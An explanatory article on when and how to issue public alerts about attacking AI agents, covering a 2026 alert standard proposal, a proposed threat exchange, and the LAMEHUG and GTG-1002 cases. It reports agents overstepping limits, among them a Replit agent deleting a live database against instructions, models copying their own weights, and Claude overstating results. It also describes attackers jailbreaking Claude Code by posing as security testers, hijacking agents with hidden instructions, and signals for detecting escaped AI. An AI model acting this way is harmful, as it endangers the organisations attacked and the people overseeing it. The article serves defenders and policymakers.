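# Public alerts about detected AI agent threats: timing, audience and channels

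## What a public alert is and who it is for

A public alert about an AI agent threat is a notice, open to anyone, that describes harmful activity by an AI agent so that other organisations can detect, block or prepare for it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. Companies sell agents for programming and office work, and attackers use the same products.

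When an AI developer (a company that trains AI models and runs them for itself or its customers) detects an agent attacking other organisations, it has to decide whom to tell and when. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this decision in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored was using its programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets, and had broken into a handful of them. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It also told industry partners, on a date it does not give. It told the public on 13 November. An organisation that Anthropic had not already told, and that had no other source, learned of the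 campaign about two months after Anthropic did.

### Three kinds of agent threat

An agent threat is harmful activity in computer systems carried out mostly by an AI agent. Who can warn others, and who is willing to, depends a good deal on how the agent came to do harm.

In the 2025 campaign, human operators directed the agent by picking the targets and approving the main steps. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators got past the model's safety training by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests. In an attack of this kind, the developer may see more than any single victim, because the agent's instructions pass through its servers. It can also issue a warning fairly comfortably, since the wrongdoer is someone else, although the warning reveals that its safeguards failed for a time. The developer can't see the instructions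 if the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who have proposed a common standard for agent alerts, count this among the more worrying prospects. In such cases, the first warning has to come from a victim, a security company or a government.

An attacker can also hijack an agent that someone else installed for honest work. In the 2025 s1ngularity attack, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, attackers used their targets' own agents to get data out. The developer may see only slightly odd activity on a paying customer's account. The agent's owner has better evidence in its logs, but it is a victim with customers to reassure and may have no one on staff who can write an alert.

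Sometimes an agent exceeds what its operator authorised without any outside attacker, for instance by entering systems unrelated to its task. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a model that tries to copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or widen its access rights, and they think AI companies are uniquely placed to set traps for such behaviour in their own models. The organisation that detects the activity is then also responsible for it. It could probably warn earlier and in more detail than anyone else, but it also has the strongest reasons to keep quiet, including legal liability.

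The issuer (the organisation that writes and sends the alert) may not know at first which of these it is looking at. A fake security test and a real one that has overrun its limits can look alike for days. But a victim can block the traffic without knowing which it is, so the issuer has little reason to delay a first notice until it finds out.

### What an alert contains

Security alerts predate AI agents. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines them as brief technical notifications, usually for human readers, about current vulnerabilities, exploits and other security issues. They usually include a summary, a detailed description, the affected platforms, the estimated impact, a severity rating, mitigation options, references, and the dates of creation and modification. The guide distinguishes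 alerts from threat intelligence reports, which are longer prose documents about who is attacking and how. In practice, the distinction is not always kept. Mittelsteadt and colleagues count Anthropic's thirteen-page account as an alert, although its form is closer to an intelligence report.

The most useful part of the description is usually what a defender can search for. An indicator of compromise (IOC) is a specific trace of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe how the attacker works, from general aims to the exact order of operations.

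*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, a scheme that defenders call the Pyramid of Pain. File hashes are at the bottom because an attacker can recompile the program to give it a new hash, which the old one no longer matches. IP addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace. Above them come artefacts such as the pattern in which malware contacts its controller, then the attacker's tools, and at the top tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), where a change can mean devising a whole new attack. TTPs therefore stay useful for longer, but they take intensive effort to work out and identify an attack less precisely. In January 2023, AlienVault, an open community for threat information, had about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type, compared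 with 631 entries for attacker groups, each a combination of TTPs.

Agents probably make the traces at the bottom of the pyramid even less reliable, because a capable agent can change its code and addresses during an attack. These traces are still worth using. Paine and colleagues point out that an attacker may not bother to change a known trace, so a defender who ignores it can miss an easy chance to detect the attack. Defenders can also search old logs for newly published traces and find break-ins that nobody noticed at the time. A late alert therefore still has some value for readers who kept their logs.

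In 2016 Johnson and colleagues described extracting indicators from alerts as largely manual, slow and prone to error. A machine-readable alert puts the same content in a fixed data format, such as STIX, that security software can read without a person retyping it. The attackers of September 2025 reached several operations per second at their peak, so they could do a lot during an afternoon of retyping.

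### How far a notice may travel

Much threat information never becomes a public alert. It moves through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), whose members usually come from one sector, and through computer emergency response teams (CERTs), often national bodies that handle incidents and publish warnings. Informal sharing groups may be open to anyone, but formal ones, according to Johnson and colleagues, may charge fees, admit only firms from a given industry, require a sponsor or put new members on probation.

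Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far a notice may be shared. FIRST, the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, maintains this set of labels. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, adopted the current version, 2.0, on 1 November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. The protocol has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The limits below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

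| Label | Whom the information may reach |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it, for example those present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and among its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels |
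| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source. This protects the trust on which sharing depends, but it takes time. If a company holds an AMBER notice and sees the same attack moving toward a hospital that is not its client, it must ask the source before passing the notice on. FIRST allows a GREEN community to be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country, but a firm that employs none may still hear nothing. CLEAR is for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. That test is hard to apply to an alert about a live attacker, because the attacker can read the alert too.

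The protocol also doesn't require a source to lift a label's restrictions after a set time. The source can do so voluntarily, and Johnson and colleagues recommend a way to mark the change, with a date, when the reason for secrecy has passed.

### Who needs to hear

Known victims need a private notice rather than a general alert. The notice should tell them which of their accounts and machines the agent reached, and the issuer should send it as soon as it has reliable information to share.

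Likely next targets are harder to identify. The September 2025 campaign targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, so no single-sector ISAC or single-country CERT would have covered them all. Potential targets have no damage to investigate yet, so they want a notice to include something they can block or a weakness they can fix before the agent arrives.

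Other AI developers and cloud providers can cut the attacker off, which a target cannot do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to swap one model for another inside the same attack software. If so, a ban at one company does not end the campaign while the other companies are unaware of it. They cite an intrusion into Mexican government systems and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers had paired OpenAI's models with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that in its own case it could see only what happened on Claude.

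When a security vendor adds a malicious domain from a public alert to its filter, it protects customers who never read the alert. Paine and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign that such a filter stops before some recipients have clicked the link.

Small organisations outside any sharing group depend on vendors and public notices. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the overhead and expertise required by sharing systems often deter small organisations from joining. These organisations can still be attractive targets. Paine and colleagues describe a small manufacturer that makes one critical part for a large supply chain and has only basic security. It has no team to investigate intrusions, but it can load a list of indicators into its existing equipment if someone provides one.

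The wider public, including researchers and legislators, reads alerts to understand the threat. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging how common or how capable offensive agents are. This audience can wait longest for an alert, but it also needs information that a firewall doesn't, such as how somebody arrived at a figure like "80 to 90 percent".

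### Broadcast and selective disclosure

Broadcasting an alert means publishing it openly so that any defender in any sector or country can use it. Selective disclosure means sharing threat information only with recipients the holder chooses, such as partners, members of a group or an authority.

Anyone who shares threat information selectively has to work out in advance who is at risk, which may be hard for a developer that sees only one part of a campaign. A public alert lets defenders decide for themselves whether it is relevant to them. They can also pass it on, translate it and build it into products, whereas recipients of a private notice have to follow its sharing label and any agreement they have signed.

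Selective disclosure leaves out firms that the holder of the information does not know or trust, which in practice tend to be small or foreign. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object in particular to early sharing with unspecified "partners", because outsiders cannot tell whether they included anyone relevant. Broadcasts also have gaps, because some organisations do not read alerts and others read them but have no staff to act on them.

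An attacker can also read a public alert and learn everything in it. The likely response is what NIST calls threat shifting, in which the attacker changes its timing, target, resources or method to get around a defence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that agents might read alerts and adapt. A private notice gives away less, but the attacker usually has some sign of detection already. Anthropic was banning accounts during its ten-day investigation, and a banned user knows that something has gone wrong. The only drawback of publishing is therefore the extra knowledge it would give an attacker who has already lost access.

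An issuer can use both methods in turn. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) invites companies to voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents, including forthcoming publications, with the agency and its partners, and lists notifying victims as one of the agency's possible next steps. Johnson and colleagues describe another technique, the tear line, in which the author separates the indicators from the confidential account of how the issuer obtained them, so that the indicators can be released alone.

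### Why the rules for software flaws fit imperfectly

Security researchers already disclose software flaws in stages. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software maker privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want timeliness rules for agent alerts to draw on this practice, with adaptations.

The waiting period makes sense on two assumptions, that attackers may not yet know of the flaw and that somebody is preparing a patch. Publishing on the first day would then inform attackers before users could protect themselves. In an active attack, the attacker already knows the method and keeps using it during the wait. There is often no patch to wait for, either. If an agent gets into thirty organisations with stolen passwords, no single vendor can fix the problem. Each organisation has to act for itself, and it cannot do so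 until somebody tells it about the attack.

Some delay is still defensible. Johnson and colleagues warn that disclosure at the wrong moment can impede an investigation or spoil a planned takedown of the attacker's infrastructure. A hasty alert may also be wrong. In the 2025 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so an investigator who trusted the agent's own records would have exaggerated the damage. These reasons justify a delay of days much more easily than one of months.

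The harder case is an agent that exploits a flaw the software maker doesn't know about, because a full alert would reveal the flaw to other attackers. The issuer could publish the traces and the behaviour at once and withhold the details of the flaw until the maker has a fix. A deadline seems the most useful thing to borrow from coordinated disclosure, so that the issuer eventually publishes the details even if not everyone feels ready.

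### Five dates and a test of use

Five dates make it possible to compare one incident with another:

- when the harmful activity began
- when someone detected it
- when the first victim received notice
- when the first partner received notice (another developer, a vendor, a sharing group)
- when the first public notice appeared

The gap between the first two dates measures how long detection took. It would be unfair to count it as part of the warning delay, which starts at detection. The detection date can itself be ambiguous, since an automated flag may come well before anyone understands what it means, and issuers do not always say which of the two they are counting from. If an issuer reports that it told partners but not when, nobody outside can judge whether the partners had time to act.

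Each incident should be judged by what a defender could do with the notice, as well as by how quickly it came out. Johnson and colleagues want indicators to be timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. A reader might be able to load the notice into security software the same day, search old logs with it or change a vulnerable setting, or might learn only that such attacks now happen. A notice published the morning after detection, with nothing in it to block or search for, may well help defenders less than a detailed one published a week later.

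## The 2026 proposal for a common agent alert standard

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published a report on detecting agents that attack computer systems. In it, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common standard for public alerts about such agents. They expect most alerts to come from AI developers and the other companies whose services agents run on, because these companies can see how customers misuse their models.

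The standard's first goal is what the proposal calls "ecosystem-wide broadcast", meaning prompt public notice of detected threats so that defenders everywhere can respond. Alerts should also contain enough detail to block an attack and should help defenders and policymakers judge what attackers can do with agents. The proposal lists the parts a standard needs and leaves the wording to whoever drafts it. It calls for that work to start soon, because companies have only recently begun to publish such alerts and habits that form now will be hard to change.

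### Four complaints about existing alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues base their case for a standard on four complaints, which they illustrate with reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than a survey of all published alerts.

The 2026 proposal describes the threat data as inconsistent. One OpenAI report lists the attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures systematically, whereas Google's threat tracker mentions them within a narrative, so defenders have to pick them out. Specific indicators, such as addresses and file hashes, rarely appear.

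They also find little detail on models and methods. Anthropic and Google named "Claude Code" and "Gemini" without a version number, although a detection rule built around one version may miss another. They say companies also leave out the orchestration framework (the software that splits an attack into tasks and assigns them to models) and the jailbreaking techniques that got a model to ignore its safety training. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which did explain that the operators posed as security testers. But *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the general point. It catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents, and for 390 of them the sources contained nothing on how the safeguards had performed. Many of those disclosures concern flaws that researchers found, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of attack alerts alone.

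Another complaint is that some claims lack definitions or evidence. Anthropic attributed the September 2025 campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving supporting evidence. It also did not explain how it measured the agent's 80 to 90 percent share of the work, or whether that share accounts for the human effort of building the attack software.

Finally, companies release information slowly and selectively. OpenAI publishes its reports every few months, so it may not disclose a threat detected just after one report until the next. Anthropic published its report long after the campaign was active, and some companies share early information only with unnamed partners.

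An issuer would struggle to address all four complaints together. Gathering evidence for an attribution can take weeks, so waiting for it would delay publication even further. The obvious solution is to publish a short notice first and a fuller report later, but the proposal does not separate the two.

### Definitions, formats and distribution

The proposed standard would begin with common definitions for terms such as "AI agent" and "degree of attack automation". Such terms are hard to define. Mittelsteadt and colleagues quote a submission to NIST in which Anthropic acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition yet.

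Two later papers contain material a drafter could use. Kumar and colleagues sort agents into four levels of autonomy, based on the authority the agent exercised in the event rather than what its maker advertises: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. In July 2025, for example, a programming agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. They code the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several serious commands without approval for each one, but within a task a user had given it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the autonomy an agent's design allows from the autonomy it had during the incident.

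Either scheme would be clearer than an unexplained percentage, but neither would settle every case. In the September 2025 campaign, people approved the main steps and the agent carried out the rest. That could count as approval-gated or semi-autonomous, depending on how much weight one gives the approvals.

Alerts under the standard would come in two forms, one for people and one for software. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider the machine-readable form essential because agents attack at machine speed, but they do not choose a format. *DisCTI* (2026), a paper on distributing threat information, describes an existing format, STIX, which represents indicators, attackers, attack patterns and campaigns as separate objects and records the relationships between them in further objects. Software can then follow the links from a known group to the techniques it uses. For agent alerts, issuers would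 also have to agree where to put the model version and the orchestration framework. If each issuer wrote these into a free-text field, software could not compare alerts.

The standard would set expectations for sending alerts directly, in addition to publishing them on a website. They would go to affected parties and to those who can disrupt the attack, such as another AI developer or a cloud provider. This would help reach the many organisations that never look for alerts. Somebody would have to keep a list of working contacts, but the proposal doesn't assign that job.

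The timing rules would start from coordinated vulnerability disclosure and allow for the possibility that attacking agents read alerts and adapt. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to change their methods soon after publication, so an alert is most useful for only a short period. They take this as a reason for timely alerts, but it seems a better reason to make alerts quick to use, since attackers can adapt whether an alert is published on the second day or the sixtieth. Software-readable data and simultaneous delivery would help defenders act before attackers adapt. The case for publishing early depends more on the damage an attacker can do before the alert is published.

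### The Pyramid of Pain and the content of an alert

An agent alert would include the usual items from NIST's guidance, such as affected platforms and mitigation options, and details specific to agents. The issuer would name the exact model and checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and describe the jailbreaking techniques and the orchestration framework. The issuer would also report whether the attackers hijacked other agents, whether several agents worked together, and how much of the attack was automated.

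For the threat data itself, Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators from file hashes at the bottom to TTPs at the top. The security analyst David Bianco introduced it in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). According to slides by the security company FireEye (2014), the pyramid also measures how difficult the information is to obtain, and hashes are by far the highest-confidence indicators.

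The proposal gives IOCs low priority because a capable agent can change low-level traces quickly. It cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 79 percent of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware. In such attacks, the intruder typically uses software already on the victim's machines, which leaves few of the traditional traces. However, the figure covers all kinds of attacks, not only those involving agents. An attack without malware leaves no malicious file to hash but may still come from an identifiable address, so the finding is a better argument against relying on hashes than against relying on addresses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues keep IOCs in the standard because they put TTPs in context and speed up the cleaning of infected systems.

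The standard would focus mainly on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), for which defenders already have a shared vocabulary. Some TTPs describe what the proposal calls "invariant behaviors", actions that an attacker cannot avoid without giving up the goal. For instance, someone who wants to steal a database has to read it. But legitimate users read databases too, so defenders need to know what else to look for before they can use such a behaviour as a warning sign.

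Tool use would also have high priority. In the pyramid, tools are the attacker's software. For an agent, they include any program or service it calls while working. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that an agent can't vary these easily, because only some tools suit a given purpose, certain tools need a lot of computing power, and few are available inside a breached network. They cite a study of privacy risks to people who use agents as evidence that tools leave a recognisable pattern in network traffic. This leaves open how well such patterns would identify attackers who try to hide them. Elsewhere they warn that attacking agents may blend in with the legitimate agent tools on a network. A signature based on tools could then also flag legitimate agents.

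The standard would leave room for a newer category, indicators of behaviour (IOBs), which describe chains of actions rather than single traces. According to the proposal, this field needs more work before defenders can share such indicators reliably. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence from interviews with 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. The interviewees had little faith in timing, such as continuous activity at an inhuman pace, because it is easy to imitate. They had more confidence in two other signs, an agent doing far more than its task requires and an agent applying great sophistication to a trivial goal. Nobody has validated these signs against a confirmed case of lost control.

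Putting TTPs first makes sense for detection over weeks or months, but less so in the first hours of an attack. A small firm can load a list of addresses into its firewall, but it needs an analyst to turn a description of behaviour into a detection rule. Addresses are also the easiest part of an alert to automate. Amazon's MadPot, a network of decoy systems that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe in an appendix, can turn a newly identified threat into protective rules for Amazon's cloud customers within 30 minutes. The standard could therefore prioritise traces when an alert is new and add the full account of behaviour as soon as someone has worked it out.

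### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

The same report proposes a new institution, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE). Its members would be AI developers, including smaller ones, and cloud providers from many countries. An attacker can divide an operation into harmless-looking tasks and give them to different companies' models, so that no company sees enough to recognise the attack. The exchange would combine what each company sees.

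It would have three functions:

- **Collect:** gather signals from members and outside partners and analyse them for patterns of malicious activity.
- **Communicate:** receive threat reports, issue alerts, and pass indicators to affected organisations and to sector bodies such as ISACs.
- **Act:** coordinate members as they disrupt an attack, for example when a cloud provider shuts down the attacker's computing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues leave the details of this function to later research.

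To keep up with agents, members might have to share raw data in near real time. North American electric utilities already do something similar through a programme called CRISP, which covers about 70 percent of the continent's electricity market. Participating utilities install a device that automatically sends data on network activity to a central team of analysts. The exchange could place comparable sensors where customers' requests reach its members' models. But the data they collect might include chat logs and the models' written reasoning, which are far more sensitive than most records of network traffic.

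Mittelsteadt and colleagues take their main inspiration from the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house for information about scams. Members share signs of fraud from their own services, which other members use to protect their customers. PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing* describes the exchange as a British non-profit that belongs to Oxford Information Labs, a research organisation, with Google as co-founding partner. Google Cloud Community's *Let's Stop Chasing Ghosts* also lists the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as a founder and dates the launch to January 2025, when the exchange held 40 million web addresses and domains. The ACE proposal dates the launch to 2024. The exchange held 1.2 billion signals when IT Brief New Zealand reported on it.

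This record shows that large competitors will share threat data if the arrangement suits them. Probably the most informative figure, cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, is that about 60 percent of shared signals were new to the organisations that received them. IT Brief New Zealand also reports that Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, studied 37 platforms for the joint analysis of fraud data and found that most concentrate on domestic markets. A global exchange is therefore possible but unusual.

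It is less clear how far the comparison applies to agents. A fraudulent domain name is short and contains little private information, and any recipient can block it. It is also near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain, among the indicators that the alert standard gives low priority. The ACE would have to exchange descriptions of behaviour and perhaps chat logs, which are harder to share and interpret. Signal counts also do not show how many scams the exchange has stopped. Cifas, a British fraud prevention service with nearly 800 members, has joined the exchange. In a statement by Cifas, a co-founder of the exchange says that the signals can now drive takedowns in real time, but she gives no figures.

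Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that public alerts will still be necessary even if governments and companies build the ACE. Joining a sharing system takes money and expertise. Members often receive a lot of data with little analysis or context, which a small organisation can't easily turn into detection. An alert comes with the analysis already done. Many sharing bodies also serve only one country or a small group of friendly ones. The ACE is meant to avoid these faults, but its designers expect it to have limits, and it may never be built. Its funding could create another gap. The Global Signal Exchange supports itself with membership fees and exempts only a few bodies, such as national police forces. According to the proposal, similar fees would reduce the ACE's public value.

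Another difficulty is that the industry would lead the exchange, so AI companies would help decide what the public learns about attacks that used their own products. The proposed safeguard is government funding under a contract that commits the exchange to the public interest. Bollinger and colleagues prefer a monitoring body that is independent of the leading AI developers and has steady funding from outside the industry. They also acknowledge that companies hold much of the best evidence, such as internal records of requests to models. Unless companies gave it access, an independent body would have less to report, even though it would be freer to publish.

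### Records for warning and records for learning

The alert standard mainly concerns agents that attack others. For attacks on agents, Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of 17 reporting fields with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. They want the fields to serve several purposes, including reconstructing incidents and providing legal evidence, but do not say which ones belong in an urgent warning. The table sorts the fields by what another organisation could act on.

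| Part of the incident | Useful in a public warning | Mainly for investigation and learning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its course of action | Origin of outside data; autonomy exercised | Message histories; reasoning text; data read and written; autonomy allowed by design |
| The agent's capabilities | Available tools and versions; tools used; actions on the operating system | Trust boundaries; agent identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
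| Sub-agents and coordination | Orchestration protocols | Planned architecture; architecture in use; communication logs |

The origin of outside data is probably the most valuable field for a warning. If hidden instructions in a document or web page hijacked one company's agent, other companies can keep their agents away from that source. A list of tools with version numbers lets them check whether they run the same software. Message histories and communication logs are more useful to an investigator trying to find out which step went wrong, and they may be too long and too private to publish. A public alert should never contain authentication tokens, because a token can work like a password, but the service that issued a stolen token needs to know about it immediately.

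The Agent Incident Registry is almost entirely for learning from past incidents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidate events. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, with disclosure dates from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needs a supporting source and a verbatim quotation from it, so the registry can't warn anyone of an event before somebody else has made it public.

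Alerts would still benefit from the registry's distinction between harm that a real party suffered and harm that someone only showed to be possible. Real harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or the responsible disclosure of flaws, and in 179 of the 202 that came from attacks in the wild or from agents failing without an attacker. A defender deciding what to deal with today needs to know which kind of event an alert describes.

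The registry's main purpose is to improve safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. They found that every InjecAgent case starts with an attacker's instruction, whereas 92 of the registry's records involve no attacker. They warn that the registry cannot be used to measure how often agents fail, because it contains only what people chose to disclose and one research site supplies a large share of the records. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

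### Deadlines, adoption and a steward

The proposal criticizes slow alerts and calls for "timeliness expectations", but it sets no deadline in hours or days and doesn't specify which event the time would be measured from. As written, it can't be used to judge whether Anthropic's interval of about two months between detection and publication is too long. Whoever writes the final version will have to set a deadline, and companies that publish every few months will have a reason to argue for a long one.

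Adoption would be voluntary. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that companies have sometimes resisted formal systems for sharing threat information, and may embrace the standard, adopt it unevenly or ignore it. Part of the reason is that an incident report can associate a company with unsafe products, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out. That paper suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation, to make companies less hesitant. Confidential reports may help an industry learn, but they do not warn people outside it. A voluntary standard is likely to be weakest when a company's own agent has exceeded its limits, because the company then has to publish evidence against itself.

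The standard also has no steward to write and maintain it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest starting with an industry consortium, which could revise the text quickly as knowledge of agents improves. Their first choice is the Agentic AI Foundation, which has many member organisations and already maintains technical standards for agents, such as the Model Context Protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has more experience with security, but they note that its membership is small and entirely American. Neither has yet earned trust worldwide, so they would like a body such as NIST or FIRST to develop the standard further in the medium term.

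There is little sign of progress. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues wrote that no security reporting standard for AI agents existed. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but according to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), it prioritizes making agents secure and able to work together, which is a different task from setting rules for alerts.

Moving fast is also risky. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that insecure infrastructure is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Its example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to share routes for traffic. The protocol cannot verify this information, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube domestically accidentally took it down worldwide. Even since then, networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version. Frequent revision, which Mittelsteadt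 and colleagues recommend, would correct a poor definition of "agent" fairly easily. It would be harder to add checks on who may send an alert once thousands of security products accepted alerts without them.

### Leaks and false reports

The alert proposal does not list data leaks or falsified reports among its limitations, although its authors discuss the sensitivity of shared data at length in connection with the ACE. They recommend techniques for analysing data without handing it over in full, and research into the least information members would need to share.

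An incident report can expose customers' data, trade secrets and how a company detects attacks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that organisations are unsure of their legal liability when they share such information, and that there is no dedicated, secure infrastructure for comprehensive incident reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a threat in which someone attacks a system that must report incidents, purely so that the report will reveal confidential information.

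Their main answer is to separate the evidence an organisation keeps from the information it discloses. For standardised reports, they recommend fixed categories instead of narrative text, with each category broad enough to cover many incidents so that readers can't identify the victim. This would suit a registry but would work much less well for an alert, because defenders need the specific address, tool or software version. An alert issuer would do better to remove the victim's details and keep the attacker's.

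A compromised agent may alter its own logs, and an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may design an attack that leaves no trace in the required fields. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want tamper-resistant records of what an agent read and did, though they consider the completeness and reliability of reports an open research question. Agents are also getting better at writing plausible reports of incidents that never happened. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could flood regulators with these reports to distract them from real incidents. It suggests linking each agent to an identifiable person or organisation, which might discourage false reports but would not help much with agents that remain anonymous.

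Most issuers under the alert standard would be well-known companies whose identity a recipient can check, which gives some protection against false alerts. But an honest issuer can still pass on false data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case in which attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies into decoy systems that researchers used to collect threat data, and other organisations then blocked those domains. Machine-readable alerts would spread such a mistake faster than a person could notice it, so the standard would need a quick way to correct or withdraw an alert. The proposal covers alert metadata but has no rule for withdrawing alerts.

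## Two alerts of 2025: LAMEHUG and GTG-1002

Without an agreed standard, each issuer decides how soon to publish and how much to include. In 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's national CERT, warned the public about malware called LAMEHUG one week after it first heard of the attack. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the September 2025 campaign, which it calls GTG-1002.

### CERT-UA's notice on LAMEHUG

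On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA received information that someone was emailing Ukrainian government bodies while posing as a ministry representative. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) reports that the emails carried an archive called "Appendix.pdf.zip", which contained a program with the same name and the extension ".pif". The sender used a hijacked email account and controlled the malware from compromised legitimate servers.

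Much of what LAMEHUG did was ordinary for spyware. It recorded details of the computer and its network connections, searched the user's folders for Office, text and PDF files, and sent copies out. Unusually, it got its commands from a language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which it reached through Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models. It sent the model written descriptions of each task and ran the commands that came back.

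LAMEHUG used a model but was not a full agent. Its developers had written the descriptions into the program in advance, and CERT-UA mentions no loop in which the model looked at the results and chose the next step. The alert is still a useful comparison, because a model that writes commands can word them differently each time, which makes searching for specific commands unreliable. The parts around the model are more stable. For example, LAMEHUG always needed to reach Hugging Face, and it saved what it found in a fixed folder.

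CERT-UA published its notice on 17 July. Mittelsteadt and colleagues date the case to June 2025, but according to CERT-UA, the first report arrived on 10 July.

The notice includes details that defenders can search for: the name of the attachment, two other file names under which CERT-UA found variants, the exact folder path, the model and the service that hosted it, and the two methods the variants used to send data out. According to the AI Incident Database, which republished the notice in translation, the original contains further technical data. Attackers can easily change most of the listed details, and the variants show that these attackers were already changing some of them. But the details were at most a few weeks old when CERT-UA published them.

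CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state, but the translated notice gives no evidence for the link. Critics later said Anthropic's attribution lacked evidence too, so the problem isn't limited to AI developers. Missing evidence matters less when a notice's readers can act without knowing who the attacker is.

### How the LAMEHUG warning travelled

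CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, posted an official English version, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), on 28 July, eleven days after the original. It keeps the name of the attachment and the general behaviour, but it is much less useful to a defender because it leaves out the folder path, the other file names, the model and any mention of Hugging Face.

Other organisations filled part of the gap. The Hacker News (2025), a trade news site, covered the notice in English, apparently within days. The security company SOC Prime wrote detection rules that work with many kinds of security software and tagged them with CERT-UA's alert number so customers could find them. Readers have to register to use the rules.

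Splunk, another security company, later analysed samples of the malware. One posed as an image generator and did produce pictures from prompts through Hugging Face, while a separate part of the program ran the malicious commands. A user who thought they had installed an image generator would expect it to connect to Hugging Face, so the connection is a weaker warning sign than it first seems.

There is also a public list of traces in OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, with twelve file hashes (probably three for each of four files), one web address and its domain. These come from a later analysis and may differ from what CERT-UA published in July. CERT-UA did not have to choose recipients for any of this. It published once, and companies that it may never have dealt with turned the notice into products.

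### The dates of GTG-1002

Anthropic's account gives a firm date for only one of the five events.

| Event | LAMEHUG | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity began | Not given; by 10 July 2025 | Not given; before detection in mid-September 2025 |
| Someone detected it | 10 July, when CERT-UA received a report | Mid-September |
| First victim received notice | Not given | Not given; during the ten-day investigation |
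| First partner received notice | Not given | Not given |
| First public notice | 17 July | 13 November |
| Time from detection to public notice | 7 days | About two months |

Anthropic acknowledges that the operators avoided detection long enough to launch their campaign. A victim deciding how far back to search its logs therefore needs the start date more than the detection date.

The ten-day investigation would have ended in late September, about seven weeks before publication. Anthropic gives no reason for the gap. It may have kept analysing the data, or the authorities may have asked it to delay publication.

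The interval may simply be how long Anthropic takes to publish. In June 2025, the company identified an earlier campaign in which a criminal used Claude Code for large-scale extortion. It described that case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a collection of cases published in August. The two intervals are about the same length, although the later case involved a suspected state and government victims.

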